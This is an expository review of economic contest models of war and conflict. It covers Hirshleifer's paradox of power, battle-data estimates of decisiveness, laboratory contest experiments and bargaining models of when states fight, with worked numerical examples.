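Hirshleifer argued that an army gains most when it goes from slightly smaller than the enemy to slightly larger, which puts the turning point at equal forces. The military historian Trevor Dupuy drew curves from battles between Allied and German troops in the Second World War, and they turn close to that point. Ewerhart proved that a smooth rule that treats both sides alike and depends only on the ratio of forces cannot turn exactly there. That favours the difference form, although a ratio form with a high m comes close.

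Hwang tested the forms on 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe, using the number of soldiers on each side. He fitted a combined formula with a mixing parameter that equals 0 for the difference form and 1 for the ratio form. The estimate was 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22, which is consistent with the ratio form and strong evidence against the difference form. However, the ratio form predicted outcomes only slightly better, classifying 68 percent correctly compared with 65 percent for the difference form.

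Decisiveness in those battles was about 0.70, which implies that returns fell from the first soldier. For 188 observations from the Second World War, Hwang estimated m at about 3.42. At that value, returns would rise until a side had about 84 percent of the enemy's strength and a 35 percent chance of winning. Between armies of equal quality, a two-to-one advantage would win about 62 percent of the time with the earlier estimate and 91 percent with the later one. The two estimates are not strictly comparable because the later data record ratios of "combat power" instead of numbers of soldiers, which also kept Hwang from testing the difference form on them.

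Rotte and Schmidt (2002), in *On the Production of Victory*, studied battles from 1600 to 1973 and found that superior numbers remained important throughout. In the estimates that Jia and Skaperdas reproduce, raising the attacker's force ratio by one, from an average of about 2.2, adds about 5 percentage points to its chance of success. Better leadership adds 45 points, and better morale adds 27. An attacker with twice the defender's numbers might therefore gain more from a better general than from more troops.

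Jia and Skaperdas give several reasons to distrust such figures. The historians who scored morale and leadership already knew who had won. Many records omit artillery and tanks. The course of a battle can also change the forces committed to it. A side sure of winning may hold troops back, which would make the data understate how much force contributes to victory, or a side sure of losing may give up, which would make the data overstate it. Jia and Skaperdas expect this problem to be worse in small battles than in large ones.

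Estimates from battles may not apply to disputes between states. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the standard ratio of national military capabilities predicts the outcomes of militarised disputes barely better than random guessing. They used machine learning to build a far better predictor from the same data. National capabilities therefore help predict who will prevail, but the simple ratio is a poor guide to how much another unit of strength would improve a state's chances.

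## Why the richer side may put less into fighting

A state's capabilities include much that it never commits to a conflict. In the lottery contest for a province, wealth makes no difference as long as both states can afford the brigades they want. In 1991, Hirshleifer instead let each side divide its wealth between producing goods and fighting, and made the goods the prize. The poorer side then tends to devote a larger part of its wealth to fighting than the richer side does, and often ends up with a larger share of the total than it started with. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power.

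### Producing and fighting

Let A have wealth R1 and B have wealth R2. A unit of wealth yields one unit of goods if its owner puts it into production, or one unit of force if its owner puts it into fighting. If A spends F1 on fighting and B spends F2, their joint output is

Q = R1 + R2 − F1 − F2

The two sides then contest all of Q under the ratio rule. A's share p1 is F1^m/(F1^m + F2^m), where m is decisiveness, and B's share p2 is the rest.

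Suppose A moves one more unit from production to fighting. Its share of output rises by m·p1·p2/F1, so it gains that fraction of Q. Output falls by one unit, but A loses only p1 of that unit, because B would have taken the rest. A stops when the gain equals the loss, and B does the same, which gives

F1 = m·p2·Q and F2 = m·p1·Q

If A fought more than B, A would have the larger share. But the two equations say that the side with the larger share fights less. Both can hold only if the two sides spend the same amount and split the output equally. Putting F1 = F2 back into the formula for Q gives the result that Garfinkel and Skaperdas derive:

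F1 = F2 = m(R1 + R2)/(2(1 + m))

Only total wealth appears on the right-hand side, so the initial division of wealth doesn't affect how much either side puts into fighting. This is because all the goods go into one pool, and a unit withdrawn from production shrinks the pool equally whoever withdraws it.

If m = 1, R1 = 140 and R2 = 60, each side spends 50 on fighting, which is 36 percent of A's wealth and 83 percent of B's. A produces 90 units of goods and B produces 10, and each takes 50. With secure property, A would have kept 140 and B 60, so the fight makes B as rich as A but poorer than it would have been in peace.

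A still has 90 units it could turn into force. If it turned 40 of them into force, its share would rise from 50 to 64 percent, but output would fall from 100 to 60, and A would end up with about 39 units instead of 50. Even if B spent all 60 of its units on fighting, A would still do best with about 50 units of force.

Here A starts with no force and stops adding it because each further unit would mean giving up goods that it expects to keep. A garrison, by contrast, discourages reinforcement because A already has the force.

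### When the poorer side runs out

The equal split requires that B can afford to match A. According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas, the poorer side's wealth must exceed m/(m + 2) of the richer side's, which is one third when m is 1.

With 180 against 20, B falls far short. It spends all 20 on fighting and produces nothing. A then chooses F1 to maximise its share of its own output,

(180 − F1)·F1/(F1 + 20)

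which is greatest when F1 is about 43. A spends 24 percent of its wealth, output is about 137, and B takes 32 percent of it. B's share has risen from 10 percent of the wealth to 32 percent of the output, and its income of 43 is more than double what it began with. Caruso, in *A Survey of Theoretical Economic Models of Conflict*, sets out Hirshleifer's names for the two cases. In the strong form of the paradox, the two sides end up with equal incomes. In the weak form, their incomes are unequal but less so than their initial wealth.

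The weak form depends on how decisive the contest is. For 180 against 20, the same calculation gives these results.

| m | A spends | B spends | B's share of output | B's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 20 | 32% | 43 |
| 2 | 45 | 20 | 17% | 22 |
| 3 | 42 | 20 | 10% | 14 |
| 4 | 38 | 20 | 7% | 10 |

At m = 3, B's share of output equals its share of wealth, and at higher values of m the richer side, A, gains relative to B. A gains because a two-to-one advantage in force becomes more valuable as m rises, not because it escalates. Its force stays at about twice B's throughout and declines slightly at the end. That advantage gives A about twice B's share when m is 1 and almost fourteen times B's share when m is 4. B would add force in response if it could, but it has nothing left to add.

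If the sides start closer together, the reversal happens at a higher m. With 140 against 60, B matches A until m reaches 1.5, and its share of output stays at or above its 30 percent share of the wealth until m is almost 4. Hwang estimates decisiveness at about 0.7 for seventeenth-century battles, which would leave the side with 20 units 39 percent of the output, and at about 3.4 for the Second World War, which would leave it 8 percent. Those estimates are for battles, however, and a division of goods between two economies may be much less decisive.

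Politics may be less decisive too. Hirshleifer's *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (2000) applied the choice between production and conflict to redistributive politics as well as to war. Durham and colleagues use the paradox to explain why political systems redistribute income from rich to poor. Hirshleifer concluded in 1991 that conflict "can become an income-equalizing process", as quoted on UCLA's *Jack Hirshleifer* page. But in 1995 he wrote that the richer half of the population surely has more political strength than the poorer half.

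### Why the source of wealth matters

In these examples, the richer side spends at least as much on fighting as the poorer side, but a smaller share of its wealth. However, a side that is richer because it is more productive can spend less in absolute terms too.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas give the two sides different productivities, β1 and β2, and find that the ratio of B's fighting to A's is (β1/β2) raised to the power 1/(m + 1). Suppose m is 1 and each side has 100 units of resources, but A turns each unit into two units of goods while B turns it into one. A then puts about 44 units into fighting and B about 62, because A gives up two units of goods for each unit it puts into fighting and B gives up only one. A produces 112 of the 150 units of output and receives 62, while B produces 38 and receives 88.

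The result also depends on how production works, which the simple model treats as the sum of what the two sides put in. Garfinkel and Skaperdas warn that the two sides need not spend equally if each side's contribution has diminishing returns. Hugh Neary's model, as Caruso describes it, allows for such returns, and in one outcome only the richer side arms. The richer side's last units of wealth add little to output, so it gives up little by turning them into force, whereas the poorer side would give up a lot. Neary's example is an imperial centre and its tributaries. In the same model, neither side arms when total wealth is very low, contrary to the idea that scarcity breeds conflict.

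Defences can also protect the richer side. In Herschel Grossman and Minseong Kim's model, which Caruso's survey also covers, each side builds defences and then decides whether to attack. The security of each side's property depends on how effective offensive weapons are and how destructive fighting is, not on how much property each side has. If attacking is ineffective enough, neither side attacks and the richer side keeps its wealth. But if attacking is effective and does little damage, a relatively poor side can do better than it would if property were secure.

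### Testing the paradox

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the model in 24 experiments with 279 people. They compared the equilibrium with a cooperative outcome, in which players hold back from fighting so the group earns more. Some players met a new partner in each round, and others kept the same one throughout.

The equilibrium predicted behaviour far better, but players moved somewhat towards cooperation. They did so more when they had fixed partners, and more in the sixteenth round than over the whole experiment. Partners' departures from the equilibrium also tended to be similar, so a player who fought less than predicted was likely to face a partner who did the same. Durham and colleagues read this as a sign that people were learning to cooperate.

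In the example of 140 against 60, if both sides cut their fighting from 50 to 25, output would rise from 100 to 150 and each would receive 75. Matching cuts like these raise both incomes and keep the split equal, so the drift towards cooperation does not count against the paradox. *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict* (Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam, 2019) cites the experiment as support for the paradox.

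Other experiments with the choice between production and conflict found larger departures. Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues found that repeated meetings greatly reduced fighting because some groups stopped altogether, often after a costly start. Clarke and Sopher (2017), in *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, gave players unequal resources and let them bargain, with a winner-take-all contest if they failed to agree. Most players spent too much preparing for the contest, yet many then compromised when fighting would have earned them more. How much a laboratory player spends on force therefore doesn't reliably predict whether the player will fight.

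Durham and colleagues also point to wars that small nations have won against larger ones, notably the Vietnam War. Such cases fit the paradox, but they also fit the simpler explanation that a small nation will fight harder if it cares more about the outcome than its opponent does, even in a contest where wealth has no effect.

### When extra wealth is worth less

So far each unit of wealth has been worth the same to its owner, whether rich or poor. If instead each further unit adds less to the owner's well-being than the last (concave utility), wealth can affect fighting even when neither side can produce.

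In *The Power of Money*, Schroyen and Treich (2016) identify two opposing effects of wealth on the incentive to fight. A rich player loses less well-being from each unit of money it spends, but it also gains less well-being from a prize paid in money. They model three contests, and which effect applies depends on whether the players spend money, compete for money, or both.

| Contest | What is in money | Who puts in more effort | If the richer player gets richer |
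|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege (status, wars of ideology) | Effort only | The richer player | It does more, its rival less |
| Ability (sport, education) | Prize only | The poorer player | Both do less |
| Rent-seeking (lobbying, lawsuits) | Effort and prize | Usually the richer player | It does more, its rival less |

The last row includes "usually" because its result assumes that people become more cautious about one risk when they face more of another. Under another standard assumption, that a person's dislike of a given risk does not change with wealth, the two effects cancel exactly, so wealth makes no difference.

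In the province example, the two effects can nearly cancel. Suppose that A and B are equally rich, that the province is worth 100 units of wealth to each, and that a state's well-being is the logarithm of its wealth. Each sends about 22 brigades if each has 100 units of wealth, and about 25 if each has 1,000. Ignoring the money spent on brigades, the tenfold increase in wealth cuts the gain in well-being from winning by 86 percent and the loss of well-being from spending one more unit by 87 percent. Spending rises because the loss shrinks slightly more than the gain.

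If the prize were glory instead of money, greater wealth would lower the cost of fighting but not the value of the prize. With the same logarithmic rule, states ten times as rich would send ten times as many brigades. If the prize were money but the effort was hard work, players ten times as rich would each do only about a seventh as much, provided each hour of work was as tiring as the last.

A rich state may therefore lose interest in a valuable oilfield and still spend heavily on a war of ideology. Schroyen and Treich conclude that theory does not support a general claim that the rich lobby more, or that poverty and inequality increase conflict. In all three of their contests, however, the poorer player does less when the richer player becomes richer.

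### An experiment with larger budgets

Baik and colleagues ran a lottery contest at the University of East Anglia to see how changing only the budget affects bids. Groups of three students competed for a prize of 180 tokens, and each group stayed together for 25 rounds. In every round, each student received a budget, chose how much of it to bid and kept the rest. A player who cared only about average earnings would bid 40 tokens whatever the budget. About 90 students took part at each budget size.

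| Version | Budget per round | Extra payment that students could not bid | Average bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | None | 46.4 |
| Medium | 180 | None | 69.5 |
| High | 540 | None | 45.9 |
| Wealth | 180 | 360, paid once | 46.6 |

Bids rose by half when the budget doubled from 90 to 180, then fell back when it tripled to 540. Both changes were much too large to be due to chance, while bids at budgets of 90 and 540 did not differ significantly.

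The first change is fairly easy to explain, because a budget of 90 rules out higher bids, and 29 percent of the bids in the Medium version were above 90. A larger budget also leaves more room for mistakes. But mistakes cannot explain the second change, because the High version left the most room for them.

The Wealth version tests another explanation. Students had the same budget as in the Medium version, so they could make the same bids, but they also received 360 tokens that they could not use in the contest. Their bids were a third lower than in the Medium version and almost the same as in the High version. Having more money was therefore enough to lower bids, and Baik and colleagues conclude that winning matters less to richer players.

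This explanation works only if students thought about the money in the session separately from everything else they owned. At the experiment's exchange rate, 360 tokens were worth £10.80, which is too small a share of a student's total wealth to noticeably reduce the value of a £5.40 prize. Screens reminded students of the extra payment after every round, which may have encouraged them to think of it separately. Baik and colleagues' explanation also relies on an aversion to risk, but they measured each student's willingness to take risks and found no significant link with bidding.

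The effect is also the opposite of what Schroyen and Treich's model of rent-seeking usually implies, which is that more wealth for everyone raises spending when players both bid and win money, as the students did. Baik and colleagues give a numerical example with risk-averse players in which bids first rise and then fall, so the result is possible in theory but depends on the details.

Evidence from other experiments is mixed. Peter Moffatt and Chowdhury reanalysed 39 contest experiments and found the same rise and fall in bidding as budgets grew relative to the prize. But Curtis Price and Roman Sheremeta found more conflict when players received the money for 20 rounds at the start than when they received a smaller budget each round.

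The three students in each group had the same budget, so the experiment shows only that people may fight less over a given prize when they are all better off. Baik and colleagues say the natural next question is how a rich player behaves against a poor one, which the experiment did not test.

### When the richer side fights more

The paradox can disappear when the stakes are large compared with what both sides own. Suppose the province is worth 100, A can afford 20 brigades and B can afford ten. Both send all they can, A wins two times in three, and after costs A expects about 47 and B about 23. A starts with twice B's resources and expects to gain twice as much. *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, a lecture, calls this outcome "scarcely paradoxical". A state spends each extra unit of wealth on force until it can afford the 25 or so brigades it wants.

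A rich side also spends more if its money has no other use. *The Game of Marginal Utilities* (Sonin, Gaitsgori and Malinovsky, 2026) studies players who must divide fixed budgets among several projects. A player who puts x into a project receives a·x/(b + X), where a measures how much the project can return, b is what outsiders have already put in, and X is the players' total investment in it. Richer players invest at least as much as poorer ones in every project.

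Diminishing returns restrain a rich player only when it has something better to do with its money. Suppose there are two projects, with a = 100 in the first, a = 32 in the second, and b = 10 in both. A has 82 units to invest and B has 10. In equilibrium, A puts 60 into the first project and 22 into the second, while B puts everything into the first. A's last unit returns only 0.31, compared with about 1.09 for B's. A would have stopped much earlier if it could have kept the money. Similarly, a defence ministry that loses whatever it does not spend would keep buying weapons long after they stopped being worth their price.

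The paradox also assumes that both sides are fighting for the same thing. Stergios Skaperdas and Li Gan modelled a contest in which the loser in effect dies and the winner keeps whatever remains of its own wealth. Schroyen and Treich explain that the richer player then fights harder, because a given expense matters less to it and survival is worth more. With 140 against 60, m = 1 and each unit of wealth worth the same, A spends about 38 and B about 23, and A survives 62 percent of the time. A still spends a smaller share of its wealth, 27 percent against B's 38. When each side could take the other's goods, both spent 50. B now spends less because it can no longer win any of A's wealth.

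Bakshi and Dasgupta (2021), in *Internal v. External Rent-seeking with In-group Inequality and Public Good Provision*, question the idea that fighting costs the poor less. People who earn little give up little income when they fight, but they may also be less effective at it. Lobbying organisations want skilled lawyers and experienced journalists, and modern armies need highly trained technicians. If the skills that make people productive also make them good at fighting, low earnings give the poor no special reason to fight. The idea is weaker still where people are rich because they inherited land or shares, since they keep that income when they fight.

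In Bakshi and Dasgupta's own model, two communities contest a sum of money, such as foreign aid or mineral revenue, and the members of each community contest their side's share. Each community has a rich, a middling and a poor member, who pay voluntarily for a shared good such as religious institutions or festivals. If the rich pay for most of it, taking money from them leaves less of the good for the whole community. As members who are not rich become better off, they care more about the shared good, so they have less reason to take from their own rich and more reason to take from the other community. In this model, the richer community does better in the conflict between communities, and richer individuals do better in the conflict within them. Both results are the opposite of the paradox.

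Bakshi and Dasgupta illustrate the motive with British volunteers for the South African War of 1899–1902. Working-class enlistment rose and fell with unemployment, as we would expect if people fight when they have little to lose by leaving work. Enlistment from the lower-middle and white-collar classes did not, which may mean that the national cause mattered more to them.

Bakshi and Dasgupta review field studies of unequal groups, whose findings conflict. Lars-Erik Cederman and colleagues found evidence that a group is more likely to start a conflict when its income is further from that of other groups. Anirban Mitra and Debraj Ray found that Hindu–Muslim conflict in India intensifies when the income gap narrows. Massimo Morelli and Dominic Rohner found that civil war becomes much more likely when oil is discovered in a poor group's territory, which raises both the group's wealth and the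 value of the prize. These studies measure whether conflict broke out or how severe it became, not how much each side put into it, so they cannot show whether the poorer or richer group fought harder.

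## Why the holder of a large share may prefer the existing division

The share of a province that each of two states governs matters when they decide whether to fight over it. Once they are fighting over the whole province, the return on another brigade doesn't depend on who governed which part before the war.

### When an attack pays

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states ever fight, since war destroys part of what they are fighting over and some peaceful division should leave both sides better off. He answered that states may have private information about their strength and resolve, and reason to misrepresent it, or may be unable to commit to a bargain they both prefer. Political scientists call this approach the bargaining model of war.

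Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, works out a version in which two states negotiate over territory and either can use force instead. A holds a share q, would win everything with a chance of p, and would pay a cost of c to fight. It therefore expects p − c from a war and gains by attacking only if

p − c > q

A state is satisfied if it expects no more from fighting, after costs, than it already holds. Suppose two states dispute a province worth 100, fighting costs each of them 10, and state A would win 70 percent of the time. War is then worth 60 to A. A is satisfied if it holds 80 and dissatisfied if it holds 40, although its army is the same in both cases.

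A larger share leaves A with less to win from a war and more to lose. A wins the rival's share, 1 − q, with a chance of p, and loses its own share, q, with a chance of 1 − p. After costs, its expected gain is

p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q − c = p − q − c

Each extra point that A holds lowers this gain by one point. With a cost of 10, a state that holds more than 90 would not attack even if it were certain of victory. At any smaller share, whether it attacks depends on its chance of winning. A state that holds 80 would attack if that chance rose above 90 percent. If utility is concave, A has even less reason to attack.

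The two states cannot both be dissatisfied. A is dissatisfied if p − cA exceeds q, and B is dissatisfied if 1 − p − cB exceeds 1 − q. Adding the two conditions gives 1 − cA − cB > 1, which is impossible if fighting is costly. In the example, any division that gives A between 60 and 80 satisfies both states. The threat to a division that strongly favours A comes from B. If A holds 90, B holds only 10 but expects 20 from a war.

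This proof assumes that the two states agree about who would win. If each holds half of the province and believes it would win 70 percent of the time, both expect 60 from a war and prefer to fight.

### Why a satisfied state may still risk war

If A knows how much B would lose by fighting, it can avoid war with a small concession. When A holds 90 and B expects 20 from a war, A offers B a total of 20, and B has no reason to attack. In Powell's model, bargaining never ends in war when each state knows how much the other would lose by fighting.

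If A does not know B's cost of fighting, it has to guess how much to offer. Suppose B holds 20 and would win half the time, and A knows only that B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. B then expects between 30 and 50 from a war. An offer of 50 would guarantee peace, but A does best by offering 45, with a 25 percent chance that B will refuse and attack. The lower offer lets A keep five more points whenever B agrees, which raises A's expected payoff from 50 to 51.25.

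Powell concludes that the chance of war is zero when the division of territory roughly matches the balance of strength, and that it generally rises as the mismatch grows. An equal balance is therefore safest only if the states also hold roughly equal shares. In the example, the danger begins when B's chance of winning exceeds its 20 percent share.

### Paying a poorer state to keep the peace

In Powell's model the cost of a war is fixed. In *Peace agreements without commitment* (Beviá and Corchón, 2009), each state chooses how much of its own resources to spend on fighting. First, either state can give resources to the other. Each then decides whether to declare war. If there is a war, both choose their spending, and the lottery rule decides who wins. A fraction k of all war spending is lost, and the winner takes everything that is left.

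Suppose the two states have 100 between them and k is 0.8. The table compares the wars they would fight if the poorer state held 10 and if it held 24.7.

| | Poorer state holds 10 | Poorer state holds 24.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer state's war spending | 10 | 24.7 |
| Richer state's war spending | 25.4 | 30.9 |
| Poorer state's chance of winning | 28% | 44% |
| Resources left for the winner | 71.7 | 55.6 |
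| Poorer state's expected payoff from war | 20.3 | 24.7 |
| Richer state's expected payoff from war | 51.4 | 30.9 |

The poorer state can double its expected resources by attacking when it holds 10, but gains nothing by attacking when it holds 24.7. The richer state can therefore stop the war by giving away 14.7, which leaves it with 75.3 instead of the 51.4 it would expect from fighting. The poorer state doesn't have to promise anything in return, because it no longer wants to attack.

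The transfer works because extra resources help the poorer state less and less in war. The first unit raises its peacetime holding by 1 and its expected payoff from war by about 0.61. The last unit also raises its holding by 1 but adds only about 0.10 to its expected payoff from war.

Under these rules, the poorer state attacks if its share of total resources is below k/(1 + k)², and the richer state never gains by attacking. The threshold is about 14 percent at k = 0.2 and about 25 percent at k = 0.8. A higher cost of war makes the poorer state more willing to attack because the richer state spends less on fighting and is easier to beat. If all combinations of k and inequality are equally likely, war breaks out in about 39 percent of cases without payments and in fewer than 5 percent with them.

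Payments fail when the poorer state has almost nothing. If it held only 2, the richer state would have to give it 22.7. That would leave the richer state with 75.3, slightly less than the 76.3 it expects from a war against such a weak opponent.

Payments can also fail to prevent war when almost all war spending can be recovered. In that case, the poorer state always attacks if success depends less on spending than it does under the lottery rule, and the richer state always attacks if success depends more on spending. Either way, whichever state receives a payment spends it on the war.

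A richer state that is also better at fighting may also attack. Suppose it holds 60 of the 100, each unit it spends counts for 1.5 of its rival's, and k is 0.12. It expects about 61 from a war, but the poorer state can satisfy it by handing over 4. If k is only 0.05, the poorer state would have to hand over 25 and would do better to fight.

Beviá and Corchón cite the gold and silver that the Romans paid Alaric in 409 to call off the siege of Rome, and the concessions that Britain and France made to Hitler in the 1930s, which failed to prevent war. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1997) examines a further risk of conceding land. Territory can increase a state's military strength, so conceding it may raise both the rival's share and its chance of winning a later war.

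### Who challenges the existing division

A state can also try to change the division by sending troops across the line and leaving the other side to decide whether to fight. Baliga and Sjöström (2017), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, model such challenges between two states of equal military strength. Each state decides whether to challenge without knowing what the other will do. If only one challenges, the other can give way or fight. If both challenge, they fight, and each is equally likely to win. A challenge also harms the challenger, for example through international sanctions, and only the challenger knows how much.

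Suppose the territory is worth 100, a conflict costs each state 40, and a lone challenger would win 70 percent of the time. The other state would rather give up the whole territory than fight for a 30 percent chance of keeping it. If the cost of a challenge is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the model's equations give these results.

| A's share | Chance that A challenges | Chance that B challenges | Chance of conflict |
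|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| 60 | 26% | 47% | 12% |
| 70 | 18% | 59% | 11% |
| 80 | 13% | 71% | 9% |
| 90 | 10% | 82% | 8% |

As state A's share of the territory grows, A becomes less aggressive, even though its military strength does not change. State B becomes more aggressive because it has more to gain and less to lose. Conflict requires both states to challenge, so it becomes rarer. However, B takes territory from A more often.

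The table also shows that the chance of conflict rises from 8 to 13 percent as B catches up and A's share falls from 90 to 50. Commentators call this danger a Thucydides trap, after the historian's account of how Athens's rise alarmed Sparta. Baliga and Sjöström find that the state with the growing share always becomes less aggressive, so any increase in conflict must come from the state whose share is shrinking.

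Conflict can become less likely as the smaller state catches up. If a conflict costs 20 instead of 40 and a lone challenger would win 85 percent of the time, the chance of conflict falls from 19 percent at a 90–10 division to 17 percent at 60–40. A small departure from equal shares makes almost no difference. When shares are extremely unequal and land is worth far more to a state that has very little of it, a move towards equality can make both states less aggressive.

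A state can also weaken its position by making its territory more valuable. If it builds settlements there, it may prefer giving up some of the land to risking the loss of all of it. Its rival then has more to gain from a challenge.

### Whether the larger holder can stay unarmed

Barbey counted 26 of 196 countries without an army in 2015. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2021), in *Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo*, cite this count and ask when two rivals could both do without weapons. In Beviá and Corchón's model, the states choose between war and peace before they arm, so neither can launch a surprise attack on an unarmed rival. In Garfinkel and Syropoulos's model, each state chooses its weapons and decides whether to go to war at the same time.

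Suppose the two states produce 100 between them, all of which can be seized, and war destroys 60 percent of output. B has 20 and would expect only about 10 from a war in which both sides armed, so it prefers peace to such a war. But if A has no weapons, B can win with a tiny force and take the 40 that survives, which is more than the 20 it has. B would therefore attack, so A cannot safely stay unarmed.

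For unarmed peace to last, each state must hold at least

βγ(1 − σ)/(1 − βσ)

of total output. Here σ is the fraction of output that is safe from seizure, β is the fraction of that safe output that survives a war, and βγ is the fraction of contested output that survives. In the example each state must hold at least 40 percent. If half of all output were safe from seizure and war destroyed only a fifth of that half, the requirement would fall to 33 percent.

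A could give B 20, so that B held 40 and A held 60. Neither would then gain by attacking an unarmed neighbour, and A would have much more than the 12 or so it would expect from a war. If war destroyed less than half of output, no payment could secure unarmed peace, because each state would need to hold more than half. With an 80–20 division and no payments, unarmed peace would be possible only if war would destroy at least 80 percent of output. Garfinkel and Syropoulos find the same general pattern when both states begin with a stock of weapons, although the thresholds change.

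### Why a satisfied state may arm heavily

A state with a large share may therefore have little reason to attack but a strong reason to arm. The number of brigades it needs depends on its rival's share. Suppose B holds s points of the province and would lose them in a failed attack. Under the lottery rule, with brigades that cost 1 each, B's best attack on a garrison of h brigades earns it (10 − √h)². So A needs h = (10 − √s)² brigades to make B prefer the existing division.

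| B's share | Garrison A needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 10 | 47 |
| 20 | 31 |

If B holds 25 points or more, A needs no garrison in advance, provided it can raise 25 brigades as soon as B attacks. Below that level, the less B has to lose, the more force A needs to deter it. Conceding the first five points saves A about 40 brigades.

These brigades do not give A a reason to attack. With 31 of them and a share of 80, A would expect only about 56 from a war. But an outside observer who saw that A had most of the province and a large army might wrongly conclude that it wanted the rest.

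Paying for that army can turn a satisfied state into an attacker. If A must spend m each year to keep B out, peace is worth only q − m, and A gains by attacking when

p − c > q − m

Suppose A holds 80 out of 100, would win a war for the whole 85 percent of the time, and would lose 10 by fighting. War is worth 75 to A, so A prefers the existing division if peace costs nothing to maintain. If A must spend 8 a year on a garrison, peace is worth only 72, and A does better to attack, provided that victory would end the need for the garrison. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) note in *The Armed Peace* that bargaining can break down this way when deterring an attack costs more than fighting.

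Fear of a surprise attack is a separate problem. If striking first adds f to a state's chance of winning, A gains by attacking when p + f − c > q. When 2f exceeds the two states' combined costs, both gain by striking first under some divisions. Suppose A holds 70 and would normally win 70 percent of the time, fighting costs each state 10, and striking first adds 15 percentage points. A expects 75 from a first strike and B expects 35, each five more than it already holds.

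### Attacking before strength fades

A satisfied state may also attack because it expects to become weaker. Suppose A holds 80 and would win 85 percent of the time this year, but only 30 percent of the time from next year on. Each state loses 10 by fighting. Next year B will expect 60 from a war, so A will have to concede 60 and keep only 40.

If δ is the weight A puts on all later years together, and q′ is the share it will keep in them, A gains by attacking now when

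p − c > (1 − δ)q + δq′

If δ is 0.9, waiting is worth 44 to A (0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 40), while a war this year is worth 75. A's large share today adds little to the value of waiting, because A expects to lose half of it next year.

B would like to prevent this war, but no concession it can make this year is enough. Even if B handed over the whole province for a year, waiting would be worth only 46 to A. To prevent the war, B would also have to promise A at least 72 in every later year. Once B was strong, it could expect 60 from a war, so it would have no reason to keep a promise that left it only 28. A knows this, so it attacks now. But if A expected its chance of winning to stay above about 62 percent, B could prevent the war with concessions this year.

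Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war that theorists had treated separately, including preventive wars like this one, attacks to gain the advantage of striking first, and conflicts over places that affect future strength, such as the Golan Heights in 1967.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev object that this explains why a war starts but not why it ends. If B's inability to keep a promise caused the war, fighting must remove that problem before the war can end. Destroying B would do so, but 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended without total military victory.

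One model treats war as a series of battles and finds that a large shift in power is not enough to cause one. Peace fails because each side would want to settle quickly if it were attacked by surprise, so its threat of a long war does not deter the other. Fighting destroys resources, which leaves less to gain from another attack, so a settlement can eventually hold. By then, the losses from the war may exceed the value of the territory.

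### Strength and shares in real disputes

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether war is more likely between equals or unequals. Powell's review of the statistical studies found no agreement. Siverson and Tennefoss found that an even balance was more peaceful, while Kim and Moul each found the opposite. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey found that an even balance was more peaceful in the nineteenth century but less so in the twentieth. Mansfield found that war was least likely both when power was evenly balanced and when one side was far ahead.

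The bargaining model offers one reason for this disagreement. Two pairs of states may each have a 70–30 balance of strength, but the stronger state may hold 70% of the territory in the first pair and only 30% in the second. The first pair has no reason to fight, while the stronger state in the second has a lot to gain. A study that measures only strength treats the two pairs as the same.

Bell (2017) tested the effect of strength in disputes where it was clear which state held the contested territory. When the weaker state held it, conflict became more likely as the other state grew stronger. The model predicts this because the stronger state's chance of winning rises while its share stays the same. The finding supports the claim that a mismatch between strength and shares leads to conflict, but it is less direct evidence that a strong state with a large share does not escalate.

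Powerful states may also fight more often for reasons unrelated to how they divide territory with a particular neighbour. Hegre argues in *Gravitating toward War* that larger and more powerful countries have more ability and more incentive to enter military conflicts. He finds that size and distance are more closely related to conflict than any other factor in statistical studies of pairs of states, and that most such studies do not account for size properly. A large power could therefore be satisfied with its share in one dispute and still fight more wars than a small state.

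### Equal strength in the laboratory

Experiments can vary strength and shares separately. In *When Parity Promotes Peace*, Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2013) recruited 180 students to compete in pairs for a prize of 100. In half of the sessions, each pair could agree to let a coin flip decide the winner. If either player refused, they fought a lottery contest in which one player's effort counted for more than the other's.

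| Stronger player's advantage | Stronger player's expected payoff from fighting | Expected payoff from the coin | Predicted conflict | Observed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1 | 36 | 50 | 0% | 40% |
| 4 to 1 | 64 | 50 | 100% | 63% |

Conflict was more common between unequal players than between equal ones, though by much less than predicted, and the stronger player usually started it. Kimbrough and colleagues point out that the predicted rates were 0 and 100 percent, so mistakes could only narrow the difference, and that the stronger player had just 14 points at stake in either choice. The coin gave each player half the prize on average, regardless of strength, so the experiment cannot show whether unequal strength itself caused more fighting or whether the stronger players wanted more than half.

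Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, distinguished between these explanations in an experiment with 288 students in Munich. Pairs competed for a prize of 549 points over 30 rounds, with new partners each round. A unit of effort cost the two players 4 and 5 points in one version, and 2 and 7 points in a second, much less equal version. In some treatments the experimenters proposed a split in line with the players' strengths, and the players fought if either rejected it. In others the players named their own demands and fought if these added up to more than the prize.

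| How the players divided the prize | Conflict, nearly equal strength | Conflict, unequal strength |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory proposed a split | 33.6% | 35.9% |
| Players made their own demands | 26.9% | 53.2% |

Unequal strength doubled the rate of conflict when players had to find a division themselves, but made no significant difference when the proposed split matched their strengths. Among nearly equal pairs, 46 percent settled on half each, compared with fewer than 1 percent of unequal pairs. Suggesting a split that players were free to ignore barely reduced conflict, which fell only to 51.2 percent among unequal players.

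Herbst and colleagues then ran further treatments in which the proposed split did not match the players' strengths.

| Strength | Points offered to stronger and weaker player | Stronger player rejects | Weaker player rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal | 305 and 244 | 9.1% | 29.7% |
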